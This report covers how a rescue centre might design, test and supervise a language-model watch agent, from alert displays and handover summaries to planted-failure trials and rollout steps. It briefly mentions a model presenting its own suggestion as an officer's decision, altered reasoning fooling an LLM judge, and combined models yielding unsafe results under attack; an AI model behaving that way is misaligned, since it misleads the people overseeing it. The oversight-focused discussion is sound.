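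Skraaning and Jamieson found that licensed nuclear control room operators noticed fewer plant deviations and checked system information less often when they had separate displays showing what a plant-wide automatic system was doing. A page about the agent can similarly draw operators' attention away from the shared operational picture.

Later work has not settled whether transparency improves performance. In a meta-analysis of ten studies, Rajabiyazdi could not conclude that it does on average. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, an experiment from 2025, high transparency did no better than low on a task where it had helped before. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people had to find the hostile ship among several and identify what it was doing. Explaining the aid's reasoning did not make them more accurate, possibly because people who had picked the right ship identified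 its behaviour correctly 93 per cent of the time anyway. Given these results, a rescue centre could choose to explain only what the officer cannot see at a glance.

### Confidence displays

Confidence figures are calibrated if, for example, about 80 in 100 of the alerts marked 80 per cent turn out to be right. The confidence that language models state is often poorly calibrated, as in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues. Palod and colleagues cite work by Xiong and colleagues in which models were often overconfident, particularly on questions that required specialised knowledge. They also cite a study by Steyvers and colleagues in which people overestimated models' accuracy when they saw the models' usual explanations.

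Even a good confidence score may not improve decisions. Palod and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores helped people trust a system by the right amount but did not make their decisions more accurate. An operator can't tell from a score of 80 per cent which alerts are wrong. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested confidence labels and information about an automated aid's reasoning in the same task. More information about the reasoning made people faster and more accurate, while labelling the aid as somewhat or highly confident did not improve accuracy.

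Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found something similar in a simulated ship collision task. Showing confidence estimates beside the aid's recommendations brought no benefit, but people who were told before the task which features the aid took into account followed its advice more often and performed better. The same approach would take little effort in a rescue centre. Officers should learn in training that the agent reads the typed log but does not hear the calls, and that it cannot see boats that are beyond radar range and have no transponder.

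The way a display shows uncertainty also affects how much people check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw uncertainty about a whole answer reported using the source links more than those who saw uncertainty about how its parts related to each other. The second group may have felt able to judge the answer from the display alone. One participant in that group did not check because the tool seemed to have summarised all the key information.

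A record of past results would be better than the model's own estimate. If the display shows that 7 of the last 20 alerts of this kind were real, the officer can see both the rate the centre has measured and how few cases it is based on. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 57 per cent. The display should also show where sources conflict, since a study by Kim and colleagues, reviewed by Palod and colleagues, found that visible inconsistencies and sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers.

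### Making the operator judge first

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can rely on an aid. The display may delay the aid's answer or require the person to answer first. In the allocation for the rescue centre, for example, the officer marks a search area before seeing the agent's ranking.

In an experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues review, such steps made people accept fewer wrong predictions but also fewer right ones. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. This is a practical problem because officers tend to find ways around steps they dislike.

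The formula for the accuracy of the agent and the officer together shows when the exchange is worthwhile. If the agent is right with probability $p$, forcing raises the share of wrong advice rejected by $\Delta r$ and lowers the share of right advice accepted by $\Delta a$, then accuracy improves only when

$$\frac{\Delta r}{\Delta a} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Forcing is most useful where the agent is least accurate. Suppose a forcing step leads officers to reject 20 more of every 100 wrong messages. If the agent is right 90 per cent of the time, the step reduces total errors only if officers also reject at most two more of every 100 right messages. If the agent is right 70 per cent of the time, that limit rises to eight.

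It also takes time. At half a minute each, the 109 alerts in the earlier example would take nearly an hour of a twelve-hour watch, while ten important decisions would take five minutes. The centre should keep it for choosing search areas and for closing reports of people in danger, where the officer would record a reason, such as a call from the skipper. For other messages, accepting and rejecting should take the same effort, in line with the findings of Beck and colleagues.

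Reminding operators to check an aid's advice is not a substitute for a transparent display. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, people whose trust in an aid was inappropriate received a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not make their use of the aid more accurate, but a more transparent display did.

### Catching up after a break or at the change of watch

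An officer who comes back from a break, or takes over the watch, has to catch up with an agent that has kept working. Hildebrandt argues that a transcript in order of time is a poor tool for this, because the officer has to piece together the situation under time pressure. Operators should instead be able to ask specific questions. For the cargo ship that was in two places, the answers at a 10:30 handover might look like this:

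| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What has changed since 10:00? | At 10:12 the ship's transponder gave a position 18 miles from the one at 10:00 |
| What is disputed? | The log and the 10:00 position put the ship in port, and the 10:12 position does not |
| What is stale? | The radar reading at the second position, from 10:13 |
| Who decided what? | At 10:20 the outgoing officer left the call to the harbour office for the next watch |
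| What has nobody checked? | Whether the positions of neighbouring ships have also jumped |
| What needs a decision now? | Whether to call the harbour office |

Ordinary software can fill in much of this table from the times of readings and the officers' entries. That matters especially for the fourth question, because a model that writes the history itself may present its own suggestion as an officer's decision.

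A prose summary might read, "The cargo ship is in port, and one transponder report was faulty." This is shorter and easier to read, but it presents one possible explanation as a fact. If a second ship is using the same identity number, the new officer no longer sees the only sign of it. Hildebrandt recommends that summaries list decisions, open questions and unresolved disagreements, with sources and times, and keep observations separate from interpretations. Operators should also be able to challenge a summary and ask what it is based on.

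Reassuring notes need the closest attention. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to look for security flaws in code and gave them notes from an analysis tool that were sometimes false. When a note falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, the share of real flaws the models found fell by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms, which stated that a check was missing when it was present, never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. Telling the models to be suspicious of the notes did not reliably help. When a separate call to the model tested each note against the code and the final review showed which notes had failed, accuracy with false reassurances rose by 12 points for one model. The gain for a second model was half as large and not significant.

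A handover note that no calls are overdue could mislead the next agent, and perhaps the next officer, in the same way. The agent should therefore repeat the searches behind such notes at the start of each watch.

### One alert, rewritten

A poor alert about the cargo ship might read:

> Warning: anomalous vessel behaviour. Cargo ship travelling at impossible speed of 90 knots. Probable spoofing. Confidence 94%. Investigate.

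No instrument recorded a speed of 90 knots. It comes from comparing two positions, which the alert leaves out. Spoofing, the deliberate broadcast of false positions, is a guess with no evidence behind it. The 94 per cent is the model's own estimate, and "investigate" leaves all the work to the officer. A better version gives the officer something to check:

| Part | Text | Reason for including it |
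|---|---|---|
| Headline | Cargo ship in two places: in port at 10:00, 18 miles away at 10:12 | The officer learns the problem from one line, without a theory about its cause |
| Urgency | Nobody known to be in danger. Position uncertain if the ship calls for help | The officer can decide whether to leave it for later |
| Evidence | Transponder, 10:00 and 10:12, same identity number. Radio log, 10:05: "in port", basis not recorded | The officer can check the readings without opening another screen, and can see that the log may not be independent |
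| Test | 18 miles in 12 minutes would take 90 knots. Few cargo ships exceed 25 | The officer can do the sum in their head |
| Check made | Radar, 10:13: an echo at the second position, possibly another ship | The officer need not repeat the check, and the caveat keeps the echo from looking like proof |
| Explanations | Two ships using one number, or the log is wrong and the ship is at sea. If the echo is unrelated: a late report or interference | Alternatives make it harder to settle on the first idea |
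| Next step | Ask the harbour office whether the ship is there. If it isn't, the log is wrong | One call can rule out an explanation |
| Map | Both positions and the radar echo, joined by a line | An error in matching the reports is easier to spot on the picture, as in the mazes |

The new version is much longer, so the hourly list should show only the headline and the urgency, and the rest should appear directly underneath when the officer selects the entry. The new version also leaves out the model's reasoning, since the evidence and the calculation are enough to judge the conclusion.

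If the ship sends a distress call at 10:20, the agent has to rewrite the message as well as move it to the top tier. The officer no longer needs the list of explanations, and the quickest check is to ask the caller. The message should show the two positions, the lifeboat's travel time to each, and a single instruction to radio the ship for its position.

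## Testing the operator and the agent together before use

The longer alert about the cargo ship gives the officer more to check, but an officer with a phone in one hand may still skim it. A centre can find out whether officers skim it only by running simulated watches with officers and the agent together before real use. Testing the agent alone is cheaper, but the score doesn't measure how officers respond to it. They may reject its good advice, follow its bad advice or stop looking for what it misses. A slightly less accurate agent can be more useful if its mistakes are easier to notice.

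### One set of nights, three conditions

The minimum test runs the same scenarios in three conditions: officers without the agent, the agent without an officer, and both together. When the agent works alone, the testers treat its advice as the decision. Suppose officers alone are right in 80 per cent of cases, officers with the agent in 90 per cent, and the agent alone in 94 per cent. The agent improves the officers' decisions, but the two together do worse than the agent alone. The formula for appropriate reliance shows that this happens when officers reject more of the agent's right answers than they correct wrong ones.

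An officer can't be tested on the same scenario twice, because the second time they know where the trouble is. Testers can write two versions of each scenario, with the same problem but different boats and a different stretch of coast. Half of the officers do version A alone and version B with the agent, and the other half do the reverse. The order should also vary, since people improve with practice.

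A language model can give different advice on different runs of the same night, so if the agent runs live, differences between officers get mixed up with differences between runs. Richard and colleagues describe a remedy called record and replay, in which software stores every model response and tool result from one run and supplies them again later. Every officer then sees the same wrong message at the same minute. Officers can't get answers to new questions from a recording, so the test also needs some watches with the live agent.

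The simulated watch should be as busy as a real one. Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the US Air Force's battle-management experiments, told Breaking Defense (2026) that operators in a test must be under time pressure, "not just sitting there waiting to solve a problem". A test for a rescue centre should therefore include ringing phones, a weak radio call and a log to keep up to date.

### Planting failures

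If the agent works well throughout the test, the testers learn nothing about what officers do when it fails, so they have to introduce failures deliberately.

| Trial | What happens | What testers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right | A boat is drifting, and the agent reports it at 02:16 | How much time the agent saves, and how often officers accept right advice |
| Agent wrong | The agent reports that a boat is adrift when it is fishing normally | How often officers reject wrong advice, and which checks they make first |
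| Agent silent | A boat drifts and no alert comes | Whether the officer notices, and when |
| Agent late | The alert comes after the lifeboat should have left | Whether officers wait for the agent or act on what they can see |
| Nothing wrong | Forty boats fish all night | How many needless calls and launches there are |

In some of the silent trials, the agent should read every feed but overlook the boat. In others, it should lose the radar feed, and the display should show that it last read the radar at 01:40. The second kind tests whether officers look at that line.

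The agent should fail rarely in tests, because officers who get bad advice half the time soon become suspicious. But this limits the data. Each officer can experience a first failure after a long run of good advice only once, and that moment is the closest to real use. If 3 of 12 officers follow the first wrong message, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 57 per cent. Later failures are easier to collect, but by then the officers know that the agent can be wrong, so testers should report those results separately.

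Comparing two displays takes even more data. If officers reject 40 per cent of wrong messages with one display and 60 per cent with another, a test needs about 95 wrong messages per display to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Twelve officers who each see four wrong messages provide only 48, so small centres would do better to pool their tests.

Simulated nights also contain far more emergencies than real ones, and officers in a test expect something to happen, so their detection rates are probably higher than they would be after weeks of quiet nights.

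### Measuring what officers know

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) is the standard objective measure of situation awareness. The testers freeze the simulation at a moment the officer can't predict, blank the screens and ask questions at each of Endsley's three levels. They might ask which calls are overdue, whether a certain boat is drifting or under power, and when it will reach the rocks if nothing changes. They score the answers against the simulation and then resume it.

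In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) had 31 participants run an aircraft simulator for 24 minutes, watching dials, an autopilot, radio calls and fuel tanks. The simulator froze 12 times, at random intervals of 1.5 to 2.5 minutes. At each freeze, participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of situation awareness, drawn from a bank of 91. For example, they had to say whether a pump was on, whether the fuel in a tank was rising, and whether the tank would fall below its limit in the next 30 seconds. The large bank makes it hard to prepare for particular questions. Yes-or-no questions are easy to score, but someone who guesses will get about 9 of the 18 right.

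The usual objection is that freezing disturbs the task. Participants in this experiment answered 216 questions in 24 minutes of flying, which is nothing like normal work. A real rescue centre also cannot blank its screens during an emergency. Another objection, from the system view of awareness, is that airline pilots who rely on their speed bugs would score poorly on a memory test, and so could an officer who knows exactly where on the display to look.

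Online probes avoid both problems by leaving the screens on. Testers ask a question during the work, perhaps through a phone call from a lifeboat station asking which boats are overdue, and record whether the answer is right and how long it took. This suits a rescue centre, where such calls are normal. However, the question may prompt the officer to look at something they had overlooked, which improves the awareness it is meant to measure. A slow answer may also mean only that the officer was busy. Testers can partly separate workload from awareness by timing how long the officer takes to accept the call and how long they then take to answer.

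The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks people to rate themselves after the task. Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, set out the usual version, which has ten ratings from 1 to 7. Three concern demands on attention (how unstable, complex and variable the situation was), four concern the supply of attention (arousal, concentration, division of attention and spare capacity), and three concern understanding (the quantity and quality of information, and familiarity). With the sums written as *D*, *S* and *U*, the score is

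$$\text{SART} = U - (D - S)$$

and runs from −14 to 46. Suppose an officer working alone rates understanding at 15, demand at 15 and supply at 18, which gives 18. On another night the agent misses a drifting boat and says nothing. The night feels calm, so the officer rates demand at 9 and everything else the same. The score rises to 24, although the officer knows nothing about the boat.

The main objection to SART is that people can't rate their knowledge of something they never noticed. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, criticise both SAGAT and SART as static and heavily dependent on self-reports. The criticism about self-reports applies to SART but not to SAGAT, which compares answers with the facts. For nuclear control rooms, they instead propose a model that predicts SART scores with an average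 error of about 14 per cent, so it has the same weakness as the ratings it was trained on.

The evidence on whether the measures agree is mixed. Wattearachchi and colleagues had 31 people steer a simulated swarm of 20 robots around hazards, and found that SAGAT scores correlated with both SART scores and performance. But measured awareness and self-ratings diverged in one of the transparency experiments and in the nuclear simulator. When they disagree, a centre should give more weight to questions with checkable answers. Self-ratings are still worth collecting, because an officer who rates their own awareness highly but answers badly is dangerously overconfident.

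Sensors on the body would not interrupt anyone, but they are not yet a substitute. Smith and colleagues fitted participants with six kinds, including eye trackers and scalp electrodes. Models built on these signals predicted 36 per cent of the variation in total awareness scores in new data, but none of the variation in comprehension, the level of awareness where a watch agent is supposed to help most.

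### Measuring what officers do

Better awareness doesn't guarantee better results. Wattearachchi and colleagues cite a study of pilots in a new fighter aircraft whose awareness improved but whose missions went no better, partly because they had not yet adapted their tactics. A test therefore has to measure behaviour as well as awareness.

Detection time should be measured from when the problem first appears in the feeds, not from when the agent reports it. Averages can mislead. Suppose officers alone find 5 of 10 planted contradictions in an average of four minutes, and with the agent they find 9 in an average of six, because the extra ones are harder. The averages make the agent seem to slow them down. It is fairer to report the share they found while there was still time to act, with every miss counted as too late.

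**Acceptance of right and wrong advice.** Testers need to measure separately how often operators accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. An overall approval rate is ambiguous because, as Richard and colleagues point out, it rises both when the system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine. They recommend recording the cases where operators reject a recommendation, with the reasons.

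Testers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. An officer who has stopped checking the agent will also report a low workload, so testers need other measures too, such as how many routine calls the officer answered and how many log entries contained mistakes.

To test how well an officer recovers after an absence, the testers have the officer leave the room for 15 minutes while the agent keeps watch and the situation changes. They then time how long the officer takes to answer the handover questions correctly, such as what has changed and what is disputed. Some officers should get the agent's summary and others only the ordinary log. A few summaries should contain a false reassurance, such as a note that no calls are overdue when some are.

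Before it sees any test results, the centre should also write down which results would stop it from using the agent. Otherwise it will be tempting to explain away a bad score once the system is installed and paid for.

### What sixty clean trials show

Suppose the testers plant 60 emergencies and the agent reports all of them. If its true miss rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{60}$. The largest miss rate that still produces a clean record 5 per cent of the time is

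$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

After 60 trials without a miss, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the agent misses fewer than about one emergency in 20. In the earlier example, with ten real contradictions in a watch, the agent could still miss one every second night on average.

| Independent trials without a miss | Miss rate that 95% confidence still allows |
|---|---|
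| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. One miss in the 60 trials raises the limit to 7.7 per cent.

Writing 60 different emergencies is a lot of work, so testers may prefer to write ten and run each one six times. But runs of the same scenario tend to share errors, just as repeated answers from one model do. If the correlation between runs is 0.5, the formula for repeated answers shows that the 60 runs are equivalent to about 17 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 16 per cent. If all six runs of a scenario always come out the same way, the 60 runs are equivalent to only ten trials and the limit is 26 per cent.

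### An agent that remembers its tests

Memory can make the problem worse. Suppose testers run 60 watches in a row and the agent keeps its notes throughout. In one in five such histories, the agent writes an early note that slow boats near the headland are always fishing, and then dismisses every drifting boat there. A centre that tests one history has an 80 per cent chance of never seeing this fault, however many watches it runs. If it tested 60 separate histories, it would almost certainly see the fault several times.

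Restoring the same saved memory before every run makes the runs independent, but the results then apply only to the agent with that memory. The centre should therefore repeat the test with an empty memory, one from a month of ordinary watches and one that contains a planted falsehood. Richard and colleagues describe a similar method from software testing, in which testers alter the memory, keep the environment and tools the same, and compare the results with those of an agent that has no memory. Any difference in behaviour must then come from the memory.

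Even if an agent keeps no memory between watches, variation builds up within a single watch because each step the agent takes becomes the input to the next. According to a study that Richard and colleagues cite, seven of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents reported improvements smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. A centre has to measure the variation between runs of its own agent before it can tell whether a new version is better.

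### From test results to the real watch

An assurance case is a structured way to argue that test results justify using a system. It consists of a claim about what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence from what testers observed, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim under real conditions.

For the rescue centre, the claim might be that on a night watch with all four feeds working, officers with the agent deal with at least 95 per cent of overdue calls in time. The evidence would be the simulated watches. The argument would need reasons to believe that those watches resemble real ones, including in the weather, the officers' workload and the state of the agent's memory. If every test began with an empty memory, the argument would fail on that last point, even if the results were accurate.

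Richard and colleagues conclude that the weak part of testing agents for military command is the argument drawn from the test results. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and found that these practices rest on eight assumptions, all of which agents weaken.

| Group | What established tests assume | How an agent weakens it |
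|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort behaviour into classes and try one example of each | Similar-looking actions can have very different consequences |
| | Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sources to query |
| | The set of connected systems is fixed | Somebody adds a feed or a tool after the test |
| Stability | Repeated trials come from one stable process | Variation builds up from step to step, and memory carries over |
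| | Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Memory changes while the version number stays the same |
| | The objective is fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Parts behave together as they did in separate tests | Agents interpret each other's free text |
| Supervisability | The operator understands the system and has time to step in | The agent's pace decides how much the operator has to review |

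Richard and colleagues illustrate the problem with classes of behaviour by imagining an agent that proposes two moves. One sends a maintenance unit to a different support area. The other removes the unit screening the main force, an hour before the attack. A tester who groups both under "reassign a unit" and tries only the first learns nothing about the second. On composability, they cite an experiment in which two models each complied with fewer than 3 per cent of attacks when attacked alone, but an attacker who combined them got unsafe results 43 per cent of the time.

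Richard and colleagues inferred the listed weaknesses from descriptions of agents and testing methods. No experiment supports the list as a whole, and classified programmes may already handle some of the weaknesses. The list also applies less to agents with restricted access. For example, a watch agent with read-only access to four feeds can't do much that testers failed to foresee, and its connected systems stay the same unless someone adds to them. Restricting an agent therefore also makes it easier to test.

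They reach a similar conclusion about claims. Public testing practice can't support a broad claim that an agent is safe for command work, but it could support narrower ones as the methods mature:

- The agent works acceptably in one stated role under stated conditions.
- Its steps are sound, as well as its final answers.
- Software checks the most consequential actions against fixed rules before they happen.
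- Its results vary between runs by a known amount.

Checking the steps is laborious, but the agent's written reasoning can mislead a language model that does the checking. Richard and colleagues cite work in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but none of its actions, raised such a judge's false positives by up to 90 per cent. For planted contradictions, testers already know the right answer, so ordinary software can do most of the scoring.

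They propose ten claims for specifiability, stability and composability, but none for supervisability. They did not assess methods for testing human supervision, because these require experiments with people, which were outside the documents they reviewed. They also argue that nobody can judge whether an operator relies on an agent the right amount until the agent's performance has been measured, which is a good reason to run the agent-alone condition first. Because their review does not cover how to test the officer's part, a centre can use the three-condition design and the human factors measures for that.

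### Published trials of aids for analysts and planners

The Penda trial compared clinicians with and without a language-model assistant while they treated real patients. There is much less evidence from trials in control rooms and headquarters.

Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) tested a system for Brazilian Air Force analysts who identify radars and antennas in reconnaissance images. It runs offline, finds relevant passages in the air force's manual and uses a language model to answer questions from them. Four analysts took a ten-question multiple-choice test on the manual's basic principles with the manual in front of them, and the system took the same test.

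| | Score out of 10 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 10 | 26 |
| Analyst 2 | 10 | 42 |
| Analyst 3 | 10 | 23 |
| Analyst 4 | 8 | 15 |
| System, answer only | 8 | 7.1 |
| System, with a short justification | 8 | 20.3 |

Dantas and colleagues write that the system matched the human score, but it matched only the lowest of the four analysts' scores, which averaged 9.5. It took 7.1 minutes to answer with single letters, which an analyst can't check, and 20.3 minutes when it also gave a justification of two to four lines. The longer time was slower than the fastest analyst, although that was on a laptop whose graphics card was too small for the model. With only ten questions, a score of 8 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent.

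The study tested the analysts alone and the system alone, but not the two together. The analysts wrote a target report by hand and rated the mental demand of the task at 6 out of 7, which Dantas and colleagues take as support for giving them the system. No analyst has yet written a report with the system's help, although a protocol for that test is ready. Accuracy may be hard to improve. With an aid that is right eight times in ten, analysts would have to accept every right answer and reject three of every four wrong ones just to keep their average of 9.5 out of 10.

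The US Air Force has tested AI planning tools, which may not all be language models, in its DASH experiments. Breaking Defense reports that, in the Air Force's initial analysis of the first experiment, operators dealt with twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions, with machine errors "on par with human error". Air University's *Air Force Experiments with AI Boosts Battle Management Speed Accuracy* reports that a human performance unit collected data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork in the second experiment. Those are the right things to measure. The U.S. Air Force's *Human Machine Teaming in Battle Management* reports that tools in the third experiment produced options in tens of seconds instead of minutes.

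These results do not cover whether operators catch the tools' errors. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* quotes an official who said that the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. With three times as many options, somebody has three times as many to check for such mistakes. Ohlund said that none of the six tools in a later experiment was ready for planning staffs to use. The service has also announced results before finishing its analysis. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) quotes Ohlund on a "significant acceleration" in a follow-up test in May 2026 whose data the team was still analysing.

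Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a trial of mission analysis, the early stage of military planning in which a staff works out what its task is and what stands in the way. Fourteen students did the work by hand, while two used agents they had built on Palantir's software. Because the teams differed in both size and tools, the trial can't separate the effect of the agents from that of having fewer people to coordinate. A third team of two students working by hand would have helped separate these effects.

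### Where the 36 per cent comes from

The most prominent figure in this area is that planning teams with AI agents finish mission analysis 36 per cent faster. It concerns Thunderforge, a Pentagon Defense Innovation Unit programme that gives planning agents to the American commands for the Pacific and Europe. Scale AI began building the system in 2025, and Breaking Defense (2025) reported then that it would help draft plans and run simulated wargames of the alternatives. Scale AI's *Thunderforge* lists Anduril and Microsoft as partners.

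*Media Monitor* (2026), a news item from October, attributes the figure to Breaking Defense. In this version, "a leading defense research organization" tested the system independently and found that the teams were 36 per cent faster than control groups, with output of equal or higher quality. The item is about an eBook that Scale AI wrote for senior military staff. The eBook's download page, Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, is labelled as sponsored by the company. The same number appears on Scale AI's marketing page *Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense*, next to a claimed 80 per cent cut in operators' "cognitive burden", with no source for either.

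So the public sources trace back to the company that sells the system. None of these three items gives the research organisation's name, the number of teams or the method used to judge quality. The news item claims a 36 per cent saving in mission analysis, which is only one stage of planning, but the download page promises the same cut in "strategic and operational planning time".

The figure may well be right, because language models draft and summarise documents quickly and control groups are a good sign. But a commander deciding whether to rely on the agents would need the report itself and the results of trials in which the agents gave planners a wrong fact. Teams that work faster and produce equally good documents on ordinary tasks could still be worse at noticing the error.

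## Running the system on watch and deciding when to withdraw it

Even when a centre is satisfied with its simulated watches, it is safer to introduce the agent in steps, with a written criterion for taking each step and a way to return to the previous one. Testers wrote the simulations, and real feeds will contain things they never thought of.

### Three steps onto the watch

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* describes a ladder of this kind for agents that look after computer networks. On the lowest rung, the agent only retrieves and summarises information. Higher up, it suggests diagnoses, then drafts changes that it has no power to apply. At the top, it makes changes itself and checks the results. Each rung has a contract that sets the permitted tools, the evidence the agent must supply, the checks it can't bypass, a budget, a way to undo its work and an audit record.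 These contracts are only a proposal, but the survey does find that the evidence is fairly strong for agents that read and diagnose, and much less complete for agents that act.

A watch agent with read-only access stays on the lower rungs, where three steps should be enough. The numbers below are starting points.

| Step | What the officer sees | Criterion for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Nothing. Software stores the alerts that the agent would have sent | 30 watches, some in bad weather, with at most five false interruptions each, and a known cause for every problem that officers found and the agent missed |
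| Answers on request | A reply when the officer asks | 300 audited answers without a dangerous error |
| Alerts | The hourly list first, then silent messages, then sound | Each tier stays within its limit for false alerts for a month before the next one starts |

Silent running measures false alerts, stale answers and outages well because these are common, but it provides little evidence about misses. If a boat drifts towards the rocks once a month, 30 nights will include about one case, so misses still have to be measured with planted scenarios.

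While the agent runs silently, it may correctly detect a boat that nobody else has noticed, and it would be hard to defend leaving that finding in a file until morning. The centre can send the most urgent silent findings to a supervisor away from the watch, who can phone the officer. This affects the comparison little, because the software has already recorded when the agent made the finding.

The second step may be slow. The security analysts in the ten-month study of GPT-4 queries each asked about seven questions a month. At that rate, twelve officers would ask 84 a month, and collecting 300 answers would take about three and a half months. Fewer answers would be weaker evidence, since even 300 independent answers without a dangerous error show only that the rate of such errors is probably below 1 in 100. Officers could speed this up by asking prepared questions on quiet nights.

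### What to record in service

| Record | What goes into it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Alert outcomes | Whether each alert was a hit or a false alarm, and any problem that came to light without an alert | The predictive value that officers see on the display |
| Rejected advice | The officer's reason, and later who was right | Telling useful scepticism from habit |
| Stale answers | Messages that the freshness check stopped, and those that went out of date before the officer read them | Finding slow feeds and slow reading |
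| Test items | Planted problems and planted wrong messages, with the response of the agent and the officer | Measuring misses and routine approval |

Operators' reasons for rejecting advice are valuable, but asking for them must not make rejecting a message harder than accepting it. Letting operators pick from four or five reasons on one screen, and giving them a similar choice when they accept, keeps the effort equal.

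Real emergencies are too rare to test the system regularly, so a rescue centre can add test items. Airport security software already does this by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of bags and telling the screener afterwards. A rescue centre could test the agent by replaying, under an invented name, the track of a boat that drifted last year, and test the officer by having the agent send a message known to be wrong.

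Planting a false emergency in a working rescue centre is risky, so it needs strict rules. Officers treat everything as real until the software reveals the test, which it does as soon as they have made their decision. The false emergency carries a hidden mark that prevents any message about it from leaving the centre. No test runs during a real emergency.

### When approval becomes routine

Suppose officers approve 98 of the agent's 100 recommendations in a month, and an audit then finds that 10 of the 100 were wrong. Officers rejected only two, so even if both were wrong, they approved at least eight wrong ones. They caught at most a fifth of the errors. If both rejections were of good advice, they caught none. In general, if officers approve $a$ of $n$ recommendations and $w$ of the $n$ are wrong, then

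$$\text{wrong approvals} \ge w - (n - a)$$

If the audit had found two errors, the same 98 per cent approval rate could have reflected perfect judgement. Operators can't tell these cases apart from the approval rate alone, so somebody has to audit the approvals as well as the rejections.

A small audit is often enough to show that something is wrong. If 8 of the 98 approved recommendations were bad, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them 85 per cent of the time. The auditor should count only errors that the officer could have found at the time, because nearly any decision can look careless once the outcome is known.

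Approval rates rise with habit because checking rarely finds an error. If the agent is right 98 per cent of the time, an officer who checks everything finds one error in 50 checks, and learns from the other 49 that checking was unnecessary. Approval rates also rise with tempo because officers run out of time to check. Richard and colleagues point out that the number of items each officer has to watch depends on how many the system produces, not on how many staff there are, and that officers have the least time to step in when operations are busiest.

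The limit is easy to estimate. If a proper review takes $s$ minutes and the officer can give a fraction $f$ of each hour to reviewing, the number of items one person can review in an hour is

$$N = \frac{60 f}{s}$$

An officer who can spend a quarter of each hour checking items, at two minutes per item, can check seven or eight an hour. At 30 items an hour, the officer has only 30 seconds for each, so an officer who approves all 30 cannot have given each a two-minute check, whatever the log shows.

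Averages hide the worst hours. A storm might bring 20 items in an hour, which would take 40 minutes to review while the phones are ringing most. The centre then has three options:

- Call in a second officer. This is the best answer, and the expected number of items is a good trigger, since the forecast gives hours of warning.
- Throttle the agent, so that it holds back the items with the most slack. The display must show how many are waiting, and the top tier is exempt.
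- Stop asking for approval of things that are easy to undo, such as merged tracks, and audit a sample of them afterwards.

Raising the alert threshold would also cut the number, but at the cost of more misses in a storm.

### Changes that make old results invalid

Test results apply to the agent as it was when tested, and an agent can change while its version number stays the same. Richard and colleagues suggest setting conditions under which test evidence expires and naming a person responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

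| Change | Why old results may not hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or new instructions | The agent may read the same log entry differently | All recorded nights, then two weeks of silent running |
| New feed or tool | The agent can now make queries that testers never saw | Scenarios that use the new source, including one where it is wrong |
| Accumulated memory | Old notes affect new conclusions | A monthly run of the recorded nights with the current memory |
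| New display, or new staffing | Officers may check differently | Watches with officers and the agent together |
| Nothing that anybody noticed | The coast, the traffic and the habits of officers change anyway | Everything, once a year |

The first row applies only if the centre knows about the change. A supplier may update a hosted model without much notice, so the contract should fix the version and require the supplier to give warning before changing it.

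Because the agent's results vary between runs, the centre first has to run the old version several times with the same tools and starting memory. A new version counts as different only if its results fall outside the old version's range. Repeating recorded nights takes little work because software does the scoring.

Memory is the hardest to control, because deleting a false note may not remove its effects. If the agent noted that slow boats near the headland are always fishing, and later based other notes on that one, the error survives in them. Richard and colleagues say testers need separate evidence to claim that such errors have been removed. Software can use the record of sources to find every note that depends on the deleted one.

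Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European aviation regulator as saying that its proposed rules exclude "adaptive or continuous learning" from safety-related AI. A centre could come close to this by clearing the agent's memory after each watch, except for notes that an officer has approved. The agent would lose details such as which skipper never calls back on time, but the officers already know them.

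### Losing the skill to work without it

Relying on the agent may leave officers less able to manage without it. The clearest recent evidence comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after doctors there began using an AI system that points out suspicious growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the system was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The comparison covered only a few months and had no control group, so busier clinics or different patients could explain part of the drop.

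People who learn with an aid may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers, most of them junior, learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a test afterwards, and those without it averaged 67 per cent. Among those with the assistant, people who asked it to explain things did better than people who had it write the code.

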